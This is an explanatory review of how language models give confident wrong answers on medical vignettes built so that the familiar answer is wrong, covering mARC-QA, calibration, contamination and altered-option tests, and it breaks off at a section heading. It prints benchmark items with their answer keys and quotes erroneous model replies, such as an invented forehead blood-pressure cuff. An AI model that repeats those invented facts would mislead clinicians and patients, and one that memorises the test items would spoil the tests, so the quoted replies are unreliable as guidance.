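# Confident wrong answers from large language models on unusual medical cases and common-sense clinical reasoning

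## What a confident wrong answer is and how clinical reasoning is tested

A large language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions. These models do well on medical examinations, and doctors and patients use them for medical questions. They also make mistakes, sometimes without any sign of doubt.

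Suppose a doctor asks a language model for the most likely cause of the pain in this invented case. A 67-year-old woman on hormone treatment stepped off a ten-hour flight yesterday and now has a cramping pain in her left calf. Eight years ago a surgeon amputated her left leg above the knee. Because she has no left calf, the likely answer is phantom limb pain, which many people feel in a limb they have lost. Without the amputation, the flight, the hormones and the one-sided calf pain would all point to a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, and the textbook next step would be an ultrasound scan of the calf.

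A confident wrong answer is an incorrect answer that a model states without expressing doubt, backs with a high confidence figure, or repeats each time someone asks the question. A model that replied only "deep vein thrombosis, scan the left calf today" would have given a confident wrong answer.

A clinical vignette is a short written description of a patient, real or invented, followed by a question about diagnosis or care. A doctor who reads one draws up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the findings, and narrows it using the evidence. For example, a doctor would list a blood clot as a possible cause of calf pain after a flight, but would rule it out if that calf had been amputated.

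Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, cites OpenAI's o1 series as the example that set this direction. It also warns that a model can get the intermediate steps wrong.

### What examination scores measure

Much of the evidence for the models' medical ability comes from multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take in several steps. These questions test more than memory. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) separates knowledge recall (definitions, diagnostic criteria, disease mechanisms) from clinical reasoning (putting together the facts about one patient and deciding under uncertainty). It classifies Step 1 questions in MedQA, a widely used set, as recall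 and those from Steps 2 and 3 as clinical reasoning.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *MedEinst* that existing question sets mostly use standard presentations of disease. In these cases, the diagnosis usually associated with the wording is also the one the facts support. A model that matches the words to a familiar pattern will therefore choose the same answer as a model that checks each fact against each candidate disease. Adding more questions of this kind will not distinguish the two models, because that requires cases where the familiar pattern suggests one diagnosis and the facts support another.

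Sim and Chen draw a related distinction between the "reasoning outcome", which is the conclusion a system reaches, and the "reasoning behaviour", which is the flow of logic that leads there. Accuracy measures only whether the outcome is correct.

Medical educators have long had a similar worry. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey around Miller's pyramid, which George Miller introduced in 1990. At the base, a student "knows" the facts. At the second level the student "knows how" to apply them to a problem, at the third the student "shows how" in a simulated setting, and at the top the doctor "does" the work with real patients. A multiple-choice exam tests the second level at best. This matters less for human candidates, because teachers also watch them on the wards and examiners can assume that someone who knows how to treat a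 clot will notice a missing leg. Examiners cannot assume this of a language model. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that these exams have an established record with people, but that how well they assess a model's reasoning remains unclear.

Failure on unusual cases does not invalidate a good examination score, however, because most patients are not unusual cases. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues created mARC-QA, a test of 100 questions in which the familiar answer is wrong, and they concede that doctors are unlikely ever to encounter these questions.

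### Missing, invented and misapplied facts

A model could fail the amputation case in three ways. It might lack a fact, for instance that people can feel pain in limbs they no longer have. It might invent one, such as a guideline that recommends ultrasound of an amputated calf. Or it might have every fact it needs, and reproduce them when asked directly, but still diagnose a clot in this patient.

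The literature often calls all of these "hallucination". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a general survey, describes hallucination as inaccurate output in a highly confident tone that does not fit the input or the real world. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, and its classification includes incomplete chains of reasoning. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes wrong medical facts from invalid inferences drawn from correctly identified evidence, but classifies both as hallucinations. The narrower sense, an invented fact, is more useful because a "hallucination rate" based on such broad definitions does not show what kind of error occurred.

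The difference matters because the remedies differ. A reference work can supply a missing fact, and a check against sources can expose an invented one. Neither helps much with the case of the woman with the amputated leg, because the question already contains the decisive fact.

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, built a test to separate knowing a medical fact from applying it. They asked six models whether a short clinical text entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it open, and paired each item with true-or-false checks on the underlying fact. One text describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement says that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The check said that this dose is contraindicated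 because severe kidney disease greatly raises the risk of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the response was a well-reasoned "true". On the main item, one response identified the danger. Another discussed metformin's general effects without mentioning the danger, and concluded that the text left the statement open.

Across the whole test, the models averaged 0.918 on the fact checks and 0.25 on the main items. Their answers to the same item mostly agreed with each other (0.87 on average), so the errors were largely repeatable.

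That gap may be smaller than it looks. A fact check gives the model the relevant fact and asks for a yes or no, which is much easier than recalling the fact unprompted, and guessing alone would get half of the items right. There were also only ten items for each of four kinds of reasoning, and some of the marking is debatable. In one group of items, a text reports, for example, that 40% of wounds healed under a cream, with no comparison group, and the accompanying statement is that the cream works. The item template gives "contradiction" as the correct label. But the paper defines a contradiction as a text and a statement that cannot both be true, and a healing rate without a comparison leaves open whether the cream works. The paper's discussion of the results treats "neutral" as correct. If the scoring followed the template, some careful answers lost marks. The results still support the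 narrower finding that a model can endorse a fact in isolation and then reach a conclusion that ignores it.

Outside medicine, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found the same split with a different method. They put trivia questions to three small open models. If a model consistently answered a question correctly, they counted it as having the knowledge, then looked for rewordings that drew a wrong answer anyway. To check the classification, they adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction meant to favour true answers. This reduced errors made despite knowledge by as much as 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%, as expected if the models had the knowledge in the first group and lacked it in the second. Some errors made despite knowledge also came with high certainty, at rates between 9% and 43%. These proportions may not hold for large models on medical cases,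 but the results show that a model can have the right answer available and still be sure of a wrong one.

### Common sense and the Einstellung effect

When researchers in this field say that a model lacks common sense, they usually mean that it gets wrong everyday physical facts (an absent organ cannot bleed) or the first things that anyone learns about looking after patients. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues give the example of a patient who appears to be unconscious, where the first step is to try to wake the patient. In response to another of their questions, the model o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff. No such cuff exists, so the answer contains an invented fact as well as a lapse of common sense.

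The team wrote questions that need at most broadly taught, early-clinical knowledge, and kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation for a wrong answer, but doesn't rule it out for any single question.

A system can have the right knowledge and still miss the obvious. The proposed explanation comes from experiments on people. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a study in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three unmarked jars. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists a series of his problems. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the large jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-quart jar once and the 3-quart jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method solves several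 more problems. A later problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. People who have practised the method tend to use it again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20) and overlook the shorter solution (23 − 3 = 20). Luchins called this fixation on a familiar method *Einstellung*, a German word for a set or attitude of mind.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, measured how the amount of practice affects use of the short method. They randomly assigned 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of those with no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the next two problems that either method could solve. This fell to 22% after one practice problem and 7% after 40.

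In those problems the habit still gives a correct answer, though an inefficient one. A problem where the habit fails outright is a closer parallel to the amputation case. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the practised recipe gives 42, and only 28 − 3 works. Crooks and McNeil's students did much better on a problem of this type. With no practice, 95% solved it, and after ten practice problems everyone did, but after 40 the share fell to 43%. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 14 students, but habit seems to make people wrong as well as inefficient only after a lot of practice.

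Experts can also get stuck on a familiar solution. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, describe an earlier experiment in which chess experts looked for the fastest checkmate in a position that had a familiar five-move solution and a less familiar three-move one. After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking mostly at the squares relevant to the first solution.

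Applying this idea to language models means treating the training text as the practice problems. That text contains many variations of "long flight, painful calf, clot" and hardly any of "long flight, painful calf, no calf". Chen and colleagues turn this into a testable definition, which pairs a typical case with a minimally altered copy in which the changed evidence points to another disease. A model shows the Einstellung effect on that pair if it diagnoses the typical case correctly and gives the same diagnosis for the altered one.

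This definition describes behaviour without specifying its cause. Luchins could compare practised people with unpractised ones, but there is no language model without training text, so the typical case has to serve as the comparison. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. Physicians vouched for the content of the questions, but nobody has yet formally validated that the questions measure Einstellung. The name "Einstellung" is best read as a comparison with human behaviour, since the mechanism has not yet been shown.

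### How researchers read a model's confidence

A model's wording is the most natural sign of its confidence, and usually the only one a user sees. "This is a deep vein thrombosis" sounds surer than "a clot is possible". To study wording, researchers have to convert it to a scale. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between phrases such as "somewhat uncertain" and "highly certain" for scenarios that differed in the amount of prior evidence. Each scenario ran ten times. The models chose phrases consistently, but the phrases matched the evidence poorly.

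Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks for an answer to each four-option question and a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer is correct, where 100 means certain and 25 means a pure guess. When a model refuses, the benchmark records a random answer at 25%, because leaving out refusals would inflate the score of any model that declines the hard questions.

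The remaining method, sample consistency, measures how often the answers agree when a researcher asks the same question many times. It does not use the model's statements about itself. Its most common form, which *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes, is the share of answers that match the most frequent one. If 12 of 15 runs of the amputation case gave the answer "clot", the sample consistency would be 80%. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues used 15 runs and shifted the patient's age by up to ten days between them, which varies the input without changing the clinical problem.

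They also labelled a model "confidently incorrect" on a question if it was right in at most 4 of the 15 runs. A model guessing blindly among five options would be right about 3 times in 15, so it would get this label even though its answers would be scattered. The label therefore shows that a model is consistently wrong on a question, but not that it is confident in one wrong answer.

However researchers measure a model's confidence, they then compare it with the model's accuracy. Calibration is how closely the two match. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* explains that in medicine, overconfidence can lead to unsafe recommendations, and underconfidence makes a model less useful and harder to trust.

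The usual summary figure is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)² over all the answers, where p is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

If a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right, each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, so its average score is 0.4525. If another model also gets half right but always assigns 50% confidence, every answer adds 0.25, so its average score is 0.25. The two models are equally accurate, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the first model's overconfidence.

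Under this rule, a model's expected score is best when the probability it gives matches its true chance of being right. If the true chance is q and the model gives p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p. The first is a penalty for the gap between p and q, and it is zero only when they are equal. For the overconfident model, the penalty is 0.45² = 0.2025, and adding the second term, 0.25, gives 0.4525 again.

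Brier scores need to be read alongside accuracy, because a less accurate model can get a better score. Under the same formula, a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time has an expected score of 0.1875. That is lower, and therefore better, than the score of the model that gets half its answers right and reports 50% confidence, even though the guessing model is right only a quarter of the time.

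Good calibration is also not enough for a doctor who wants to know which answers to check. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. If it gave 90% for its right answers and 10% for its wrong ones, its Brier score would drop to 0.01 with no change in accuracy, and the doctor would know to check the low-confidence answers.

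## Questions written to make the familiar answer wrong

Kim and colleagues built mARC-QA to test whether language models answer wrongly out of habit, using questions whose familiar answer is wrong. They wrote all 100 questions themselves in the multiple-choice format of the American medical licensing examination. The questions cover twelve specialties, including neurosurgery and obstetrics.

The questions make the familiar answer wrong in three ways. Some put a strong cue for that answer beside a fact that rules it out. Others leave out something a doctor would need to know before acting, so the right choice is to ask for it. A third kind gives a measurement close to a cut-off at which doctors usually act, along with a circumstance that moves the cut-off for this patient. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information.

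### The patient with no brain

One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old on life support who takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. He has an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", and so has no brain or brainstem, no eyes and no limbs. A recording of the brain's electrical activity (an EEG) lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The test-taker can order a CT scan to look for bleeding in the skull, order an MRI to look for a stroke, repeat the EEG, get more of his medical history, or give plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin.

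Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the logic of this question in symbols:

- C, the cue: the patient takes drugs that thin the blood.
- H, the familiar conclusion: he has a bleed in the brain.
- B, the blocking fact: he has no brain.
- K, background knowledge: a brain bleed requires a brain.

Doctors learn to suspect a particular diagnosis when they see certain findings, unless something overrides that default. In these questions, one detail combined with background medical knowledge rules the diagnosis out. Someone who gives the familiar answer has applied the default rule and never revised the conclusion.

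Unlike ordinary contrary evidence, the blocking fact makes the familiar answer impossible. A normal scan last week would make a brain bleed less likely, and a second blood-thinning drug would make it more likely again, but no number of risk factors can cause a brain bleed in a patient who has no brain.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model without special training in step-by-step reasoning, chose the plasma and vitamin K. Its explanation, reproduced in Kim and colleagues' preprint, was that the lethargy and abnormal EEG suggested bleeding inside the skull or a clotting problem. But the patient has no brain, so an abnormal EEG is expected.

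The missing brain rules out a brain bleed, but that alone doesn't identify the right answer. Asking for more history is correct because no other option makes sense. A bleed elsewhere in the body is still possible, and GPT-4o's mention of a clotting problem could cover it. A patient without a brainstem also cannot be "lethargic" in any ordinary sense, so the reader has to interpret that word loosely while taking the missing brain literally.

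### The forehead cuff and the sleeping patient

In another question, a four-year-old boy has broken legs after a car crash. He was born without a left arm, and a month ago he lost his right arm below the elbow. An experienced nurse measures his blood pressure as 55/30 on the right arm. He is in distress and his mouth is dry. The options are an electric shock to reset the heart's rhythm, a repeat blood pressure measurement on the forehead, a cast for a broken arm, "maintenance" fluids through a drip, and discharge. The answer key lists the fluids as correct.

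OpenAI's reasoning model o1 first noted that the pressure was alarmingly low. It then judged the reading unreliable because the boy had no suitable limb for a cuff. It listed the leg, the thigh and "in some cases the forehead with specialized pediatric cuffs" as other sites, and chose the forehead. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, also went wrong by inventing a way to measure blood pressure on the forehead. According to Kim and colleagues, o1 followed doctors' common practice of rechecking a doubtful reading, even though the only site offered was absurd.

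The medicine in this question is open to dispute. An amputation below the elbow leaves the upper arm, where a cuff normally goes, so the nurse's reading may well be accurate. Shidara and colleagues nevertheless praise a newer model for recognising the measurement as unreliable. If the reading is right, a small child with broken legs has a blood pressure low enough to suggest shock from blood loss. Doctors would then give fluid or blood rapidly rather than through a slow maintenance drip. Fluids are still the best of the five options, so the answer key is still right by elimination. But o1's first mistake was about anatomy, and it made that mistake before any habit of rechecking could affect its answer.

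The sleeping patient has lived on a space station since birth, and his normal blood pressure is about 90/60. He arrives in the emergency department apparently asleep, with a pulse of 40 and a pressure of 75/59, described as critically low by Earth's standards. GPT-4o acknowledged that his normal pressure is lower than usual, but still treated the reading as possible shock and chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. It rejected the correct option, trying to wake him, on the grounds that this might not address the low pressure.

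Some concern is reasonable, because 75 is low even for him and his pulse is slow. But GPT-4o got the order of steps wrong. Trying to wake him first would take seconds, and his response would help show whether there is an emergency.

The model had the decisive information in all three cases, and in the last two replies it restated much of that information before disregarding it. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their test, where some replies never mentioned the decisive evidence and others invented a mechanism to explain it away.

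### The scores in 2025

Five physicians (three in internal medicine, one in paediatrics and one in neurology) took mARC-QA online. They had two hours, or 72 seconds a question, and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. All four scored statistically significantly lower than the physicians. o1 ranks first, with 96.5%, on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, which uses questions in the style of the licensing examination.

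Several other models scored near or below 20%, which Kim and colleagues treat as chance. Some open models with extra medical training scored close to zero because their replies went off topic. Those scores probably reflect trouble with the task format more than clinical reasoning ability.

The physicians' average of 66% is a weak benchmark because it comes from only five people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 75%. None of the five practised emergency medicine, surgery or obstetrics, although the test covers all three. Kim and colleagues attribute the 66% partly to variation in effort.

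All the leading models were overconfident when confidence was measured by sample consistency, because they repeated their answers more often than they were right. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were less accurate and even more overconfident. The same models had better accuracy and Brier scores on 254 ordinary clinical knowledge questions.

The team set each model's "temperature" to zero where the model allowed it, which may exaggerate this overconfidence. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero a model almost always takes its most probable next word. A model whose probabilities were split 55 to 45 between two answers would still tend to give the first one every time, and the small shifts in the patient's age between runs are unlikely to change that. The measure shows that an error will recur when someone repeats the question under those settings,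 but it is weaker evidence that the model assigned the wrong answer a high probability.

### The retest of January 2026

Shidara and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with the first, gave the same questions to newer reasoning models at their highest reasoning effort. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. The newer models were also better calibrated, though some overconfidence remained, especially in the smaller ones.

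"Not significantly different" is a weak claim when the physicians' average is so uncertain. The interval for Claude's score is much narrower, at 73.8% to 76.3%, but it can only reflect repeated runs on the same questions. With a new set of 100 similar questions, chance alone could move the score by about eight percentage points either way. The retest supports the conclusion that the clear deficit of 2025 had gone, but it does not establish that Claude is better than doctors at such questions.

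Both papers look separately at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. Here "reliably wrong" stands for their label "confidently incorrect", and "reliably right" means right in at least 11 of the 15 runs. These are the results for the model with the best overall score in each paper:

| Model | All 100 questions | Reliably right (of 20) | Reliably wrong (of 20) | Neither (of 20) |
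|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first test | 52% | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, retest | 75% | 11 | 5 | 4 |

Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning did better than Claude on these 20 questions, though it did worse overall. Across the five top models, the share of reliably right answers ranged from 55% to 70%. Shidara and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be less prone to fixation than people.

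That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers, because the selection is unfair to the physicians. A question enters the set only if at most two of the five answered it correctly, so they could not have scored above 40%, and they scored 36%. The arithmetic also shows that on 17 of the 20 questions, two physicians were right and three were wrong. Most members of a different panel of five might well have answered many of those questions correctly. A fair comparison would use one group of physicians to choose the hard questions and test a second group on them.

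DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20 questions that were hard for physicians and 52% on the whole test, so those questions were no harder for the model than the rest. If physicians and models were failing for the same reason, we would expect more overlap in the questions they find difficult. With only 20 questions, though, the estimate for the model is very rough (32% to 70%).

Kim and colleagues had used the same 20 questions to look for faults in the test. They reasoned that if the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, the model's answers would vary, but DeepSeek-R1's answers were mostly consistent. That is some evidence against ambiguity but none against a wrong key, because a model that always picked the better option would then be marked wrong every time. The team also inspected by hand the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians missed, and found no systematic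 flaw.

Even if the answer keys were perfect, a wrong answer could have causes other than fixation. The forehead answer could come from a habit of rechecking, a false belief about cuffs or a misreading of the amputation. Separating these causes would require the same case without the blocking fact, and mARC-QA has no such controls. The gain also might not reflect better reasoning. Newer models might be more cautious in general and choose "seek more information" more often, which could raise their scores on questions that offer that option.

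Kim and colleagues defend the strange cases as a stress test. They argue that their questions test unusual reasoning about content every new graduate knows, rather than unusual content, as questions about rare diseases do. This is a fair defence of the design, but it also means that neither the 52% nor the 75% estimates how often a model would err on a hospital ward.

In *Medmarks*, other researchers (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same questions on 61 models, from very small ones up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The models averaged 36.8%, well below their 78.4% average on MedQA. The many small models lower the 36.8% average, so it is a poor guide to how the strongest models performed.

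They also shuffled the order of the options. Across three runs, one in the original order and two shuffled, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 percentage points apart, compared with 2 points when the order was fixed. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 5 and 3 points. Grok 4's answers to some questions therefore depended on the order of the options. A consistency check that changes only the patient's age would miss this, because a model could repeat an answer 15 times and still change it when the options move. Because option order can affect scores this much, small differences between models on a 100-question test deserve little weight.

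The newest models in these studies are several releases behind the strongest models of December 2026. The scores show that this kind of error became less common between late 2024 and late 2025, and current models may well do better.

### Could the models have seen the questions?

The mARC-QA preprint appeared in February 2025 with a link to the full set of questions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The user mkieffer posted a second copy, with answers, as *M-ARC* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The four models that matched the physicians all came out after the preprint. Their developers could have collected the questions from the web as training data, and Shidara and colleagues did not test for this.

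To show that newer models avoid the trap, they print replies to the forehead question and the no-brain question. Newer models are especially likely to have seen these two in training, because the preprint had already published both in full, with the right answers marked and a paragraph explaining each mistake. A good answer to either one in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of flexible reasoning.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for signs that models had been exposed to other public sets of medical questions, which could raise their scores. They showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question, and a separate model judged whether the reconstruction matched. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions (26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus) and the weakest 9.3%. On the questions a model could reconstruct, its multiple-choice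 accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on average.

If models score 7.4 points higher on a quarter of the questions, their overall score rises by only about 2 points, whereas the best score on mARC-QA rose by 23. Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that most of the models' correct answers were on questions the models could not reconstruct. The estimate may be too high, because a model may work out a question from revealing answer options without having been trained on it, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. It may also be too low, because a model that fails to reconstruct a question may still have been trained on it.

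These results make it unlikely that exposure explains the whole gain, but they do not apply directly to mARC-QA, which Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test. Its questions are few and odd, and the most famous have published explanations, so a model might remember each one better than a routine examination question. The remaining errors are evidence against full memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answer key would not be reliably wrong on 5 of the 20 questions that physicians missed. The figures are consistent with either partial exposure or none, and testing models on new questions written by the same methods would be the most direct way to find out which is right.

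### Questions that models write for one another

One response to the exposure problem is to replace the questions regularly. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), from a team that again overlaps with the mARC-QA group, describes a system for this called MedEvalArena. Six models from different companies each write very hard examination questions. All six then judge every question, which is kept only if at least four rate it logically sound and at least four rate its medicine acceptable. This continues until each model has 50 valid questions, and then all six answer all 300.

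The team compared the finished questions with more than 200,000 public items and found no copies or near-copies. This removes the simplest form of exposure, although a model may still reuse ideas from its training when it writes. Anyone can run the process again when the set grows old.

When answering questions, the models scored from 85.7% (Kimi K2 Thinking) to 91.7% (Claude Opus 4.5), a difference that was not statistically significant. They differed much more in writing questions. The panel accepted 95% of GPT-5.1's questions, 92% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 83% of Claude's, but only 64% of Kimi's, 56% of Grok 4's and 46% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

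On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6% and the models 94.4%. That gap could be chance, because the sample was only large enough to detect differences of about 14 points or more. The models collectively got credit for a question if at least three of the six were right, and a third physician decided when two disagreed. On questions that only one physician answered, physician accuracy was 73%.

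MedEvalArena's panel of models can protect a test from leaking into training data, but it is poorly suited to finding the errors that mARC-QA was built to find, because finding a mistake that the models share requires an outside judge. If one model wrote a good trap question and the other five all answered it incorrectly, they would probably judge its answer key to be wrong, and the question would be removed. The published results suggest that this can happen. Four of the six models were 17 to 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top mark for medical accuracy if they had answered it correctly. The questions that all six judges gave the top mark were also much easier, with average scores of 98%. Physicians did not systematically review the rejected questions, so nobody knows how many good traps were among them.

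### Why a familiar answer might win

Kim and colleagues trace the errors to the way language models learn. They draw on *Embers of Autoregression*, in which McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict the next word of Internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. This should hold even when a fixed rule determines the right answer, regardless of how likely the text is.

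They tested the idea with simple ciphers that replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. How common the task was also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into a fluent but largely unrelated one, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

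The medical errors follow a similar pattern. Many medical texts presumably follow a doubtful reading with "recheck the blood pressure", while patients with no arm for the cuff are rare. A model that favours common continuations would recommend the recheck and then generate a justification for it, and o1's imaginary cuff looks like such a justification.

But the medical evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the cipher evidence. McCoy and colleagues could estimate the probability of each sentence and show that accuracy was higher for more probable sentences. The mARC-QA team chose cues and answers they believed to be common. If the explanation is right, more common pairings should produce more errors, but neither the mARC-QA team nor Shidara and colleagues report whether they do, or how often each pairing occurs in text.

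Training a model to reason reduces its bias toward likely text but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of their tests on an early version of o1. It did far better than older models on rare versions of a task, and often matched its score on the common version. But its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to produce more reasoning text before answering the unlikely ones.

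The mARC-QA retest is consistent with models tending to give the familiar answer, a tendency that longer or better reasoning can often override. It is evidence against the stronger claim that next-word training makes such errors unavoidable, since reasoning models also start from next-word training and several now match the physicians.

The retest does not show that reasoning training caused the improvement. In the first test, DeepSeek-R1 scored only two points higher than DeepSeek-V3, although both were built from the same base model and only R1 had extensive reasoning training. By the retest, developers had also changed much else, including model size and training text. Separating these causes would require models that differ in only one of these respects, and pairs of cases that differ only in the blocking fact.

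## Ordinary cases altered in one detail

A paired test gives a model the same case twice, once unchanged and once with one detail altered. For example, the woman with calf pain after a long flight could have both legs in the original and be missing the left one in the altered copy. A model that answers "clot" both times has recognized the clot in the original, so a lack of information about clots can't explain its error on the copy. A lack of information about phantom limb pain still could, so a pair rules out some explanations but can leave more than one. A trap question without a paired original, like those in mARC-QA, rules out fewer because nobody knows how the model would have answered without the trap.

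A model's answers also vary from run to run, which can look like a response to the alteration. Suppose the amputation has no effect on a model's answers, and it answers "clot" in 70% of runs of either version. By chance alone, 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) would have one "clot" answer and one different answer. Researchers can guard against this by running each version several times, or by using many pairs and comparing how many answers got worse with how many got better.

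Some alterations should change the diagnosis and others should not, and a good result on one kind is little evidence of a good result on the other. A model that ignored every added detail would do perfectly on a test of irrelevant details but fail when a detail, such as an amputation, should change the diagnosis.

### The right option removed

The simplest alteration changes the answer options but not the patient's case. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

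| Model | Right, original (of 68) | Right, altered (of 68) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table because its text assigns three of the drops in accuracy to the wrong models. The confidence intervals are also odd because every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions. The drops themselves look solid, since even DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six questions was statistically significant. That is only possible if hardly any of its answers changed from wrong to right.

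Bedi and colleagues reason that a model that works the problem through should score the same on both versions, because the medicine is the same. That assumes the two versions are equally hard for someone who does reason. This is doubtful, because a candidate answering the original can recognise the right answer on sight or settle for the least bad option, but in the altered version has to reject every other option without seeing a better one. Many of these questions ask for the "most appropriate" next step, which is a comparison, whereas "none" requires an absolute judgement. Even the clinician, who could see which answer the team had removed, did not judge "none" correct in 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because another option had become acceptable.

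Doctors would therefore probably lose marks on this format too, but the study had no human group to show how many. The interpretation of a 38-point fall depends on whether doctors would fall by 5 points or by 30. The comparison between models is more reliable because all six faced the same format, and the two reasoning models lost the least.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind on 17 models, and they also report no human scores. Their hardest questions come from case challenges in the JAMA medical journals, with four options each. When "None of the Above" replaced the right answer, GPT-5.2 chose it about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Otherwise they picked a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement option less often when it was worded differently, in only 25% of cases for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance", although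 the wrong options were the same.

The "humility deficit" in this work is the gap between how often a model chooses the right answer when it is listed and how often it rejects the wrong ones when it isn't. The gap tends to grow with model size, partly because a tiny model that scores close to 25% on four-option questions has less room to fall than a model that scores 90%. The main figures come from runs in which models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Prompting them to reason first raised the share of "None of the Above" answers by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 points, depending on the question set.

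*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents each question in seven formats, including one with the option "None of the provided options". Others drop the letters beside the options, ask for the three wrong answers, or ask for a free answer with no options. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a question only if it is right in all seven formats. A model can score low on this measure despite high accuracy in each format. If it were right 90% of the time in each, with unrelated errors, it would be right in all seven on only 48% of questions (0.9⁷). Large general models were the most consistent across formats, and extra medical training gave no advantage.

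### Puzzles and dilemmas with the problem taken out

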